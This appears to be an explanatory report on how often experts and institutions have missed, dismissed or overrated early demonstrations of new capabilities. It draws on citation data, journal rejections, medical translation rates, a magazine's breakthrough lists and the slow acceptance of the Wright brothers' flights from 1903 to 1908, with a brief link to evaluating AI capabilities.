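# How often fields have missed or dismissed early demonstrations of new capabilities

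## What counts as missing, dismissing or overrating a demonstration

The first demonstration of a new technical capability is usually modest. An airplane stays in the air for less than a minute, or a computer translates a few dozen sentences that its makers chose beforehand. Other people then have to judge whether the capability is real and, if so, whether it will develop further. Some ignore it, some overrate it and some get it about right. How often each of these happens is a question for historians of science and technology, but it has also become a practical one for people who monitor AI, because a first, unreliable success may be the only early warning of a capability that could do harm.

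To learn how often fields dismiss new capabilities, one has to know how people received all the early demonstrations, including the ones that came to nothing. Most people who hold a view on this got it from anecdotes, such as Western Union turning down the telephone or Lord Kelvin having no faith in airplanes, and concluded that experts are bad at judging new things. These stories show that experts can make this mistake, but not how often they do. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the standard reply in 1979, quoted in Science or Not's *Persecuted prophets and maligned mavericks* (2012): people laughed at Columbus and at the Wright brothers, "But they also laughed at Bozo the Clown." The technology analyst Evans argues in *Not even wrong* that calling something a toy predicts nothing about it, and neither does replying that people always call important things toys.

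### The possible verdicts

A *demonstration* shows, publicly or in a report, that something can be done at all, before it is reliable or useful. People *miss* a demonstration when the evidence exists but few people, if any, see what it shows. They *dismiss* it when they notice the claim but reject it or judge it unimportant, and it later proves true and important. They *overrate* it when they expect it to lead to much more, or much sooner, than it does.

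Under this definition, nobody can tell on the day whether a rejection is a dismissal, and plenty of rejections are sound. Evans's example is the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack from the early 1960s that carried one person through the air for 21 seconds. It burned almost a liter of fuel per second, so the pilot would have had to carry nearly two tonnes of fuel for a half-hour flight. Someone who called it a toy in 1962 was right and could have shown why with this arithmetic. Most discussions of the subject leave out cases like this because people rarely retell stories about experts who doubted something that then failed.

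Setting the attention that people gave a demonstration against its later importance produces four cells:

| | It later proved important | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| **People took it seriously** | Correctly judged | Overrated (a false alarm) |
| **People ignored or rejected it** | Missed or dismissed | Correctly ignored or rejected |

The table makes fewer distinctions than the definitions. If a technology arrives forty years after its first demonstration, the people who took the demonstration seriously were right that it mattered, but those who promised the technology within five years still overrated the demonstration.

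### Whose judgment, and by when

When people say that "the field" dismissed something, they are grouping together several audiences: insiders who do the same work, specialists in neighboring subjects, officials and companies with money to spend, and the press. These audiences see different evidence and want different things from it.

Reactions to the telephone in 1876 differed from one audience to the next. In June, at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia, Alexander Graham Bell impressed the judges by reciting Hamlet's soliloquy over the wire. Later that year, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight*, William Orton, president of the telegraph company Western Union, refused to buy the patents, and British Post Office officials passed up the English patent at about the same time.

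Orton rejected the telephone when asked about it, but his company came closer to taking it seriously, so scoring the case from his words alone would be a mistake. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, an essay drawing on participants' letters and memoirs, tells how he invited Bell to test his apparatus at Western Union in 1875. In late 1876 a railroad lawyer named Chauncey Depew asked Orton whether to invest in Bell's invention. Orton called it a toy and added that if it did prove valuable, Western Union held a rival patent and would take the business away from Bell. The next year the company began producing telephones designed by Thomas Edison. Depew published his account almost half a century later, so the wording may not be exact, but the company's conduct is consistent with it.

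People could also be right that the telephone was important but largely wrong about why. Many contemporaries expected it to be a broadcasting medium. In 1893, an entrepreneur in Hungary started a telephone newspaper that carried stock prices by day and concerts in the evening, and it eventually gained more than six thousand subscribers. Radio then made the idea obsolete. Those enthusiasts belong in the "correctly judged" cell, although they don't fit it perfectly.

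Whether a demonstration was important, and whether skeptics were wrong to dismiss it, also depends on the date chosen for judging it. Quartz lists the electric car among technologies that people once scorned. Electric cars briefly outsold gasoline cars in the United States around 1900, then were little used for the rest of the century. A skeptic who said in 1910 that gasoline would win was right for decades, but the same remark looks shortsighted from the 2020s. Both judgments are reasonable because they use different dates.

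Once the outcome is known, it is also hard to judge fairly what anyone could have known at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students short accounts of obscure events, each with four possible outcomes. Some students read only the account. The others also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was. All of them then estimated from the account how likely each outcome had been. For the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, students who had read no ending gave the British a 34% chance of victory, and students who had read that the British won gave them 57%. Reading an outcome raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by an average of about 11 percentage points. It also changed which facts in the account the students thought relevant.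 In a second experiment, students who were asked to answer as though they did not know the ending overestimated what they would have known without it.

Independent groups that repeated the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and two failures from 2024 and 2025. Both failures also looked at symptoms of depression, and they may be one study listed twice. An experiment with a different design, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found average estimates of about 61% with hindsight and 50% without. The bias is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Either way, historians can guard against it by relying on what people wrote before the outcome and asking whether their reasons were good given the evidence they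 had. The case against the Rocket Belt passes that test, since the fuel figures were available in 1962.

### Two quantities that people confuse

The *miss rate* is the share of important demonstrations that a field missed or dismissed. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of unimportant demonstrations that it treated as important. For an inventor whose idea has just been rejected, the relevant number is a third one, the chance that a rejected demonstration is important. Such inventors tend to cite the miss rate instead ("they rejected half of the great ideas too").

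Suppose a field sees 1,000 demonstrations, of which 20 will prove important. It rejects 10 of those 20 and 900 of the other 980. The field has then rejected half of the important demonstrations, but those 10 make up only about 1% of all the demonstrations it rejected.

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taken seriously** | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| **Rejected** | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

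The miss rate is 10 in 20, or 50%, which sounds like a scandal. But the field rejected 910 demonstrations altogether and only ten of them were important, about 1%. Bayes' rule, the formula for turning one of these probabilities into the other, gives the same answer:

P(important | rejected) = P(rejected | important) × P(important) / P(rejected) = 0.50 × 0.02 / 0.91 ≈ 0.011

The two figures differ so much because unimportant demonstrations far outnumber important ones. If 200 of the 1,000 were important and the field kept the same miss rate and false-alarm rate, about 12% of the demonstrations it rejected would be important. Estimating how likely a rejected demonstration is to be important therefore requires the base rate, meaning the share of all demonstrations that are important, which can't be determined from a collection of stories.

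The imaginary field also does better than its miss rate suggests. Before anyone has judged it, a demonstration has a 2% chance of being important. If the field takes it seriously, the chance rises to 10 in 90, or about 11%. If the field rejects it, the chance falls to about 1%. The field's opinion is therefore informative, but mostly when it approves, since a rejection only about halves the chance.

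Its false-alarm rate is 80 in 980, about 8%. A field could reduce its miss rate to zero by taking every demonstration seriously, but it would then have 980 false alarms. A low miss rate is therefore a sign of good judgment only if the false-alarm rate is low as well. Whether a 1% chance is small enough to ignore depends on the stakes. It may be for an investor with limited time, but not when a second look takes little effort and the thing overlooked could be a weapon.

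### Selection by hindsight

*Selection by hindsight* is the bias that comes from collecting only dismissed ideas that later succeeded. Quartz's list has this bias, because all 15 technologies on it were chosen for having succeeded. In the example above, the same approach would include the ten dismissed demonstrations and leave out the 900 sound rejections. Every rejected idea on such a list turns out to be important, whatever the true share is among all rejected ideas. The bias that Fischhoff studied distorts how a person judges a single case, whereas selection by hindsight would mislead even a perfectly fair judge, because it distorts which cases the judge sees.

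Studying only successes also spoils attempts to explain why some ideas win. The political scientist Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gave an example from her own discipline. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five governments tightly controlled their labor movements, and concluded that repressing labor helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Among a handful of East Asian countries, repression seemed to account for 56% of the variation in growth. In the wider sample, which included slow-growing countries that repressed labor just as often, the figure was 7% and the slope was slightly negative.

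Studies of vindicated inventions have the same problem. The inventor was an outsider, the established company was dismissive, and the first version worked badly, as first versions generally do. All of that may be equally true of the inventions that failed. Quartz's article asserts that its 15 technologies differ from ordinary failed inventions because "their underlying principles were sound from the beginning." That may be so, but its list includes no failed inventions, so it can't support the claim.

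Lists of this kind can also understate how often fields miss important results. An important result that everybody missed and nobody rediscovered appears on no list. Rejection can help cause the failure that later seems to justify it, because an idea without money or staff is less likely to prove important. In a real field, some of the 900 "sound" rejections would be of this sort, and it is hard to see how anyone could count them.

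Many of the famous quotations in these anecdotes are also doubtful. According to Bott's *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005), Kevin Maney of USA Today checked about half a dozen that circulate in the technology industry and found one to be genuine. Perhaps the best known is "Everything that can be invented has been invented," supposedly said by Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, in 1899. Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, traced it to a 1981 book of mistaken predictions that gave no source. The quotation reappeared in a 1984 collection, *The Experts Speak*, which took it from that book, and then in a corporate advertising campaign in 1985. In his actual report for 1899, Duell asked Congress to help improve the patent system and showed that the number of patents was rising. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reports that many researchers have looked into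 the story and found no significant evidence for it.

The same 1981 book is the earliest source Shapiro found, in *Our Daily Bleg*, for the claim that Thomas Watson of IBM saw a world market for about five computers. IBM says the claim is a garbled version of a remark at its 1953 stockholders' meeting, where Watson's son said the company had taken plans for a particular machine to some 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. That forecast was too low, but the company was already selling the machine. Scientific American has nonetheless printed the five-computer claim as fact, next to an 1876 Western Union memo about the telephone's "shortcomings." Wondermark found that a longer, ruder version of the memo is a fabrication. It seems to have first appeared in an engineering journal in 1968, from a man who had combined two versions already in circulation.

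An expert may have judged badly even if the quotation used to show it is doubtful. According to Today in Science History, Kelvin's supposed statement that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible has no known authentic source. But MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, quotes an 1896 letter in which he denies having "the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning." He did reject the airplane, but the popular version adds the claim that it was impossible. That affects how to score him, because the claim would be an error of physics rather than just a forecast that proved wrong.

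### Terms for testing AI systems

Many demonstrations in AI are deliberate tests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks used to score AI systems. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for instance by giving it tools or more attempts. When elicitation is too weak to bring out a capability the system has, there is no demonstration to miss or dismiss, so the two-by-two table has no cell for this failure.

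## How often important work is overlooked and promising work fails

Nobody seems to have followed a complete set of first demonstrations of technical capabilities, failures included, to see how well people judged them. Researchers have done this for scientific papers, for proposed medical treatments and for one magazine's lists of breakthrough technologies. These are imperfect substitutes, but unlike collections of anecdotes, they let us calculate rates.

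Counts of Nobel laureates who met resistance are hard to interpret without the total number of laureates. In accounts gathered up to 2009, 19 laureates describe how other scientists resisted their discoveries, and 24 describe how editors or referees resisted papers on discoveries that later earned them the prize. More than 500 people had won a science prize by then, so these laureates make up less than a tenth of the total, even if nobody belongs to both groups. That fraction doesn't measure how often important discoveries were resisted, because laureates who never wrote about a rejection may still have had one. The accounts are also selected by hindsight, since they come only from scientists who turned out to be right.

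### Papers that wait for recognition

Some papers attract few citations for years and then a great many, a pattern known as *delayed recognition*. People who study citations call these papers sleeping beauties. Early counts relied on thresholds that the researchers chose themselves. One physicist, for example, looked for physics papers from before 1961 with more than 250 citations, most of them late, and found 12. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) replaced the thresholds with the beauty coefficient, B, a score that anyone can compute for any paper.

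The score compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its publication year to the year in which it received the most citations. If c_t is the number of citations in year t after publication, and t_m is the peak year, the height of the line in year t is

ℓ_t = c_0 + (c_(t_m) − c_0) × t / t_m

and the coefficient adds up how far the paper fell below the line each year, relative to the citations it did get:

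B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), for t = 0, 1, …, t_m

If a paper receives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 citations in years 0 to 4, the line from its first year to its peak rises by 2.5 citations a year.

| Year | Citations | Height of line | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **15** |

If the same paper had received five citations in each of years 1, 2 and 3, its score would have been 0, because early citations both shrink the gap and increase the number it is divided by. For a paper with no citations before its peak, the formula simplifies to the peak multiplied by (t_m − 1)/2. The score therefore rises with both the length of the wait and the size of the peak, and doesn't show which one produced it. A paper that jumps from nothing to 100 citations in year 7 scores 300, and so does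 one that jumps from nothing to 10 citations in year 61.

Ke and colleagues computed B for 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences. The highest score, 11,600, went to a 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces, whose citations took off in 2002. The second-highest went to a 1958 recipe for graphite oxide, whose citations took off in 2007 once people wanted the material for making graphene. Most papers scored low, but scores ranged continuously up to these extremes, with no gap or bump separating sleeping beauties from ordinary papers. About 224,000 papers scored above 33, and 1,000 scored above 318. The rate of delayed recognition therefore depends on the chosen threshold, which can make it look common or very rare.

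Chance alone does not explain long waits for recognition. One physics paper scored 1,722 on Ke and colleagues' measure of delayed recognition, but when they randomly reassigned citations among the papers, keeping each paper's total the same, none scored above 30.

Late recognition does not always mean that someone made a mistake. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own discipline. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary described the friendships in a small social group that later split in two. Hardly anyone cited the paper for decades, until researchers writing software to find clusters in networks adopted his data as a standard test. The field that needed the data did not exist in 1977, so anthropologists had not overlooked this use.

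Citations are also a poor measure of attention. The 14th paper on the list is the 1935 argument by Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Its citations rose sharply only in 1994, yet Niels Bohr, the leading defender of the theory, published a reply within months. Physicists had noticed the paper, but few built on it. A low count doesn't show whether people never saw a result, rejected it, or accepted it but had no use for it. The growth of science also inflates late bursts of citations, since far more papers are published now than in 1935.

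The largest gap in the data is work that people missed completely. The database held 35.2 million papers, and Ke and colleagues left out the 12.8 million that nobody had cited. Most of those are probably unimportant. If some are important results that nobody has rediscovered, this method can't find them.

### What journals reject

Journals make explicit decisions, so their mistakes are easier to count. The sociologist Kyle Siler and his colleagues Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals: *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. According to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014), the three journals accepted 62, and other journals eventually published 757 of the remaining 946. Editors at the three journals had rejected all 14 of the papers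 that were later cited most, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

This sounds like a bias against the best work, but a lottery would often have done the same. Suppose the journals had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 819 that eventually appeared somewhere. The chance that none of the top 14 would be among them is

(757/819) × (756/818) × … × (744/806) ≈ 0.33

On average, a lottery would have picked one of the 14, and about a third of the time it would have picked none. The cutoff of 14 also makes the result look more striking, because the journals accepted the 15th most-cited paper, as Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?* They therefore accepted one of the top 15, or 7%, compared with 8% of all 819. Editors rejected 12 of the 14 without review, but about ten would be expected, since they rejected more than 700 of the 1,008 manuscripts that way.

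The result is evidence against the journals having great skill at spotting the very best papers. If they had been three times as likely to accept a top-14 paper as an average one, they would have missed all 14 only about 3% of the time. If they had been twice as likely, the figure would be 10%, so a modest skill remains possible. Appearing in a famous journal also brings a paper extra citations, which gave the journals an advantage that a lottery over finished papers doesn't account for.

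The journals did better further down the scale. The papers they accepted received more citations on average than the ones they rejected, and those they rejected after review received more than those they rejected without it. Among 89 manuscripts that the journals rejected after reviewers had scored them, better scores were weakly correlated with more citations later. The editors were also not trying to predict citations. Bloom (2014), the *British Medical Journal*'s executive editor, explains in a reply titled *Peer review and gatekeeping* that the journal's research editors look for effects on clinical practice and for breadth of interest.

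A much larger survey appears to show the opposite. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) surveyed researchers who had published in 146 ecology journals about where else they had submitted each paper, and obtained usable histories for 10,580 manuscripts. Only 3.8% of the rejected papers later received more citations than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

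The two results are compatible because the first is a miss rate and the second is the chance that a rejected paper is good. The medical journals missed all of the top 14, but those 14 were less than 2% of the rejected papers that other journals published. The figure from Paine and Fox is probably too low. Rejected papers appear later and in less prominent journals, which reduces their citations. Authors also seem to have underreported their rejections. At five journals that disclosed their real rejection rates, the rates implied by authors' answers were only 58% to 71% of the real ones.

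Some rejected work may fail only for lack of support. A 2009 American economic stimulus law provided a partial test when it gave the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, $1.7 billion for projects it would normally have turned down. Clancy reports a comparison by Park, Lee and Kim in which normally funded projects had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5%, and projects funded by the stimulus had a 4% chance. The agency may have chosen the best of the proposals it had passed over, in which case 4% is too high for rejected proposals in general. Even so, reviewers were only slightly able to tell the two groups apart, and a good number of the projects they ranked too low for funding would have done well with money.

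Predictions made without knowing the outcome show similarly modest skill. In *Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints* (2022), forecasters estimated the chances that journals would publish particular papers posted online early in the pandemic. For papers still unpublished when the forecasting ended, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

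The newest data come from a far larger analysis, by Sam Zhang and colleagues, of more than 110,000 manuscripts submitted to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. The University of Vermont announced the analysis in 2026. Editors rejected about 80% of the manuscripts at *Science* and more than 70% at *Science Advances* without outside review. The team could not assess the quality of the manuscripts, so it couldn't tell how many of these rejections were errors.

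Rejection by a journal is a mild form of dismissal, because the work can still reach the field through another journal. In the ecology survey, authors who had been rejected at least once submitted to an average of 2.4 journals before one accepted the paper. None of the highly cited medical papers took more than 500 days to appear elsewhere.

### Promising findings that came to nothing

Medicine has the best records of the opposite error because treatments leave records of their trials and licenses. In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003) searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six major basic-science journals for articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had become of each by October 2002.

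Of the 101, 27 had by then reached at least one published randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and 19 of those had a trial with a favorable result. Five had led to a licensed treatment, one of which doctors were using widely. With only one in wide use, the underlying rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 5%, so "one in a hundred" is a rough estimate, though the low rate of licensing is more certain.

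A newer count, *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024), covers more treatments and has a similar end point. It includes 367 treatments for 54 diseases, taken from reviews that compared animal and human results. For 281 of these treatments, more than ten years had passed since the first animal experiment.

| Share that | 101 "highly promising" findings | 281 treatments tested in animals |
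|---|---|---|
| reached a randomized trial | 27% | 40% |
| won approval or a license | 5% | 5% |
| came into wide use | 1% | not counted |

Ineichen's treatments did just as well without the label "highly promising," but this doesn't show that the label was worthless. They come from different decades, and each had already interested someone enough to review its progress. A proper test would follow findings without the label from the same journals and years, which Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did not do.

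Other evidence does suggest that people choose poorly among promising results. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (2006) describes a study of 1,026 treatments for acute stroke that researchers had tried in animals. The treatments that went on to human trials had reduced brain damage in animals by about as much as those that didn't, so effectiveness in animals did not determine which ones advanced.

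The final rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for injured rodents and found that 20% had led toward human trials. Of the 83 drugs whose outcomes were clear enough to classify, three (under 4%) were new drugs that won approval for the injury in question, and four more succeeded with qualifications. Another 29, including the cholesterol-lowering statins, had approval for some other condition. Counting all 36 as successes raises the rate to 43%, but many of them hardly vindicate the rodent study, because doctors already had the drug for another purpose. Similarly, in Ineichen's data, 31% of the treatments that had reached human studies were tested in humans before they were tested in animals.

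A 5% approval rate is the share of hopeful findings that worked out, not a false-alarm rate. It can be low even in a field that judges ideas well, if few ideas succeed. *The 5% Problem* (2026), a survey of works that cite Ineichen's paper, found that some authors take the figure as proof that animal research is exhausted, while others defend animal models as indispensable in particular areas.

### A magazine's breakthrough lists

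Medical treatments face hurdles that other technologies don't, so a count from outside medicine is useful. *Technology Review*, a magazine owned by MIT, published a list of ten emerging technologies in 2001 and has published one every year since 2003. Its editors promised that each technology would soon have "a profound impact on the economy" and on everyday life. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked up market sizes, mostly from 2015, for the 40 technologies on the lists from 2001 to 2005.

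Seven of the 40 technologies, such as "enviromatics" and "untangling code," were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only data mining had sales above $100 billion, and three more had sales above $10 billion: electronic control of power grids, biometrics and distributed data storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. Funk then searched the business press for technologies that had grown past $10 billion in sales without appearing on the magazine's lists. He found eight, including smartphones, at $400 billion, cloud computing and tablet computers.

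By this standard the magazine picked four of twelve large technologies, a miss rate of two thirds. The true rate may be higher, because Funk did not try to find every success. But some of his boundaries are debatable. He counts distributed storage as a hit because it became cloud storage, yet counts cloud computing as a miss.

The score for the picks themselves depends on the sales threshold. Four of 40 passed $10 billion in sales, but 12 of 40 passed $1 billion, which is still a sizable industry. Funk compares the magazine unfavorably with the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, whose 1967 predictions for the year 2000 were more than 40% right. But the reviewer who scored those predictions asked whether each innovation had succeeded, a more lenient test than $10 billion in sales. The score also depends on when the picks are judged. Natural language processing, which the magazine chose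 in 2001, had sales of between $1 billion and $5 billion when Funk checked. It has since led to AI chatbots, and few people would now call it a poor choice.

Funk blames the misses on the magazine's advisers, who seem to have been mainly university researchers. Their picks sound like research fields (metabolomics, glycomics, synthetic biology), while the technologies the magazine missed were products made possible by rapid improvement in chips, memory, displays and internet connections. He thinks forecasters would do better to watch those components and ask what they will soon make affordable. The idea is plausible, but Funk based it on technologies he already knew had succeeded, and he presents it as a hypothesis for others to test.

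### Applying the rates to demonstrations

Someone who knows only that a laboratory result is described as highly promising can use these counts as a starting point. In medicine, about one such result in twenty becomes an approved treatment within a couple of decades. Further information should change that estimate, and company involvement is one strong clue. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that promising findings with a company employee as a co-author moved into human trials about eight times as fast as others. Companies may speed up the work or may just choose better findings. Either way, a company's decision to spend money on a result was useful evidence beyond the published claim.

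The 5% figure is not the chance that a demonstrated capability is real. A drug that cures mice may do nothing for people, in which case nobody ever had the capability that mattered. Once a machine has flown, the capability is real, and the open questions are whether others can repeat the flight and whether the machine will become reliable and cheap enough to use. None of these studies measured how often demonstrated capabilities are repeated and become practical. Their timescales also don't apply well to other fields. The successful treatments in Ineichen's study took a median of ten years to go from the first animal experiment to approval, including years of human trials that software, for instance, does not need.

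The high miss rates are the hardest to apply to scientific fields. They come from gatekeepers who choose a few items from a large supply, and selectiveness alone produces misses. A judge with no skill who accepts 8% of items will miss 92% of the important work, while one who accepts half will miss half. A journal has limited pages and a magazine's list has ten places, but a scientific field has no such quota, and its members can look into as many odd results as they have time and money for.

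## The Wright brothers' flights, 1903 to 1908

People whose claims aren't believed often compare themselves to the Wright brothers, as supporters of cold fusion did after 1989. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered airplane in December 1903, but most of the world didn't believe it until the late summer of 1908. Many letters from those years survive, so we can see what evidence each doubter had and how hard it would have been to get more.

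### From 59 seconds to 38 minutes

On December 17, 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, the brothers made four flights into a wind of about 21 miles an hour. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered about 120 feet. Neither of the next two went farther than about 200 feet, and the fourth lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet. According to *What Dreams We Have*, a National Park Service history of the brothers' work in Dayton, the machine was not yet practical because nobody could predict how it would perform.

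In 1904 the Wrights built a new machine and moved to Huffman Prairie, a cow pasture eight miles from Dayton. They made 105 flights there that year, totaling 49 minutes in the air, an average of 28 seconds each. Someone glancing at the field from a passing streetcar would usually have seen a short hop over the grass. But Wilbur flew a full circle on September 20, and the year's longest flight, according to the timeline in *The Wilbur and Orville Wright Papers*, went almost four times around the field. The distances rose very quickly the next autumn, as Wilbur reported on October 19, 1905, to Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer and the brothers' main confidant.

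| Flight | Distance | Time in the air |
|---|---|---|
| First flight, December 17, 1903 | about 120 feet | 12 seconds |
| Fourth flight, same day | 852 feet | 59 seconds |
| Longest flight of 1904 | 2¾ miles | 5 minutes 4 seconds |
| September 26, 1905 | 11 miles | 18 minutes 9 seconds |
| October 5, 1905 | 24 miles | 38 minutes 3 seconds |

Neither brother flew again until May 1908, so for two and a half years nobody could settle the argument by watching them fly.

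### Reasons to expect failure

The best-known American attempt at manned flight failed in public nine days before the Wrights' first flight. The US Army had put $50,000 into a machine that would carry a man after Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew two unmanned, steam-powered versions, according to WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome* (2012). The manned machine crashed into the Potomac River on October 7, 1903, and again on December 8. After the first crash, the New York Times wrote in an editorial that a working flying machine was one to ten million years away. The same month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in a magazine that a flying machine could never land safely, because it would start to fall as soon as it slowed down.

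Langley's failure was good evidence against his own design and some evidence that the problem was hard, since an eminent scientist with public money had not solved it. The Army's final report on the project, quoted in *Rebuilding a Reputation*, predicted only that a useful machine would need years more work "on these lines," meaning Langley's. It was reasonable to go further than the report did and expect little from two unknown bicycle makers, but it was not reasonable to ignore people who had seen them fly.

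Wilbur himself had been pessimistic about flight in 1901. Accepting a medal in Paris on November 5, 1908, he recalled telling Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, he wrote that he had predicted men would fly someday, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, the version Time magazine printed. All three are later recollections, so the number is uncertain, but Wilbur's pessimism is easy to believe because the brothers' glider had produced too little lift that summer and they considered the season's work a failure.

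The remark suggests that someone who knew the subject about as well as anyone alive could think flight was decades away, and that outsiders were not foolish to think so two years later. It doesn't count as a dismissal, since there was no powered flight to dismiss in 1901.

False claims were common too. Nine days after the Kitty Hawk flights, Augustus Herring, who had visited the brothers' camp the year before, wrote to them that he had also solved powered flight, though he had not. In November 1905 Chanute sent Wilbur, for his amusement, a French clipping about a Frenchman said to have solved the problem "in a most simple way."

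### Newspapers and a beekeeping journal

The first newspaper story about the powered flights was mostly false. A reporter in Norfolk, Virginia, obtained the brothers' telegram home and made up the missing details, including a three-mile flight and a propeller underneath that pushed the machine upward. Frank Tunison, the Associated Press's representative in Dayton, heard the true story from another Wright brother and rejected it. He said a flight of 57 minutes might have been news, but not one of 57 seconds (the telegram had the time slightly wrong). Two Dayton papers did print accurate accounts, and in January 1904 many papers carried a short statement from the brothers.

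In May 1904 the brothers invited the press to Huffman Prairie. About a dozen reporters came, but the wind dropped, the engine misfired and there was no real flight. Three days later the machine flew about 25 feet, but only two or three witnesses remained. The reporters had reasonable grounds for doubt because they had come to look and had seen a failure.

Dayton's editors had less excuse over the next year and a half. Fred Kelly, the brothers' authorized biographer, interviewed some of them decades later for *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*. Streetcar passengers kept coming to the *Daily News* to ask why the paper printed nothing about the flights they had seen. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. Luther Beard, managing editor of the *Journal*, taught school about a mile from the field and often rode back to town with the brothers. When his pupils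 told him about a five-minute flight, he asked Orville about it. Orville said they often did that, and Beard decided it couldn't be important. In this report's terms, Beard missed the demonstration rather than dismissing it, because he knew about the flight but didn't see why it mattered. Others confused the airplane with the airship, a powered balloon, which had already flown around Paris.

The first published eyewitness account of a successful flight came from Amos Root, who sold beekeeping supplies in Medina, Ohio. He had read about the brothers, drove about 175 miles to find them and saw their first full circle. He promised to say nothing until they gave him permission, which they did just before Christmas. In *Gleanings in Bee Culture* for January 1, 1905, Root (1905) reported more than a hundred flights, the longest lasting five minutes and four seconds, in an article that also included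 moral lessons and a story about learning to ride a velocipede. His figures were correct, but he overestimated what would follow from the flights, suggesting that people might soon have no need of roads, railways or bridges.

Root had no expertise in flight and admitted that he did not understand how the propellers kept the machine up, but unlike the editors, he had watched it fly. According to Kelly, Root also sent his account to *Scientific American*, free to use, and the editor did nothing with it. An editor in New York who didn't know Root might well have hesitated over such an exuberant writer, but Root had named the inventors and their town, so the editor could easily have checked the story.

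### The Army's form letters

The brothers wanted to sell their machine to their own government. In a letter of January 18, 1905 (transcribed, with the replies, by Southern Methodist University), they described the previous year's flights and offered either machines "of agreed specification, at a contract price" or their knowledge and a license. Their congressman added a note saying he had been skeptical until people who had seen the experiments convinced him. He asked the Army to let the brothers demonstrate the machine.

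The Army's Board of Ordnance and Fortification replied that it had received many requests for financial help and did not pay for the development of flying machines, though the brothers had not asked it to. The board also concluded from their letter that the machine "has not been brought to the stage of practical operation," although the letter's first sentence described it as fitted for practical use. Chanute could not understand how anyone could have read the letter that way.

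The brothers tried again in October. The board sent back nearly the same paragraph and asked for a price, a delivery date and drawings. The brothers answered that they wanted no financial assistance, asked what the machine would have to do in official trials, and offered proof of their ability "whenever desired." On October 24, 19 days after Wilbur had flown 24 miles, the board decided that it did not care to formulate any requirements until someone showed it a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

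The board's policy was sensible, given how Langley's project had ended and how many inventors were asking for money. Its January decision is easier to defend than the October one, since the brothers had admitted they were not yet skilled pilots and had flown for only five minutes at a time. The board's mistake was to apply a rule about grants to people offering a finished product for sale, subject to trials. Sending an officer to Dayton would have cost little more than a train ticket. He probably wouldn't have seen a flight, for reasons that lay with the brothers, but he could have talked to people who had.

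### Two inquiries that worked

Frank Lahm, an American member of the Aéro-Club de France, cabled relatives in Ohio to ask whether the Wrights' claims were true. In December 1905 his brother-in-law Henry Weaver, who manufactured cash carriers for stores and had never heard of the Wrights, went to Dayton and spent about a day questioning farmers near the field and townspeople who had watched the flights. One farmer said he had seen them go around until he thought they would never stop. Wilbur told Chanute on December 4 that Weaver had cabled Paris, "Claims fully verified, particulars by mail."

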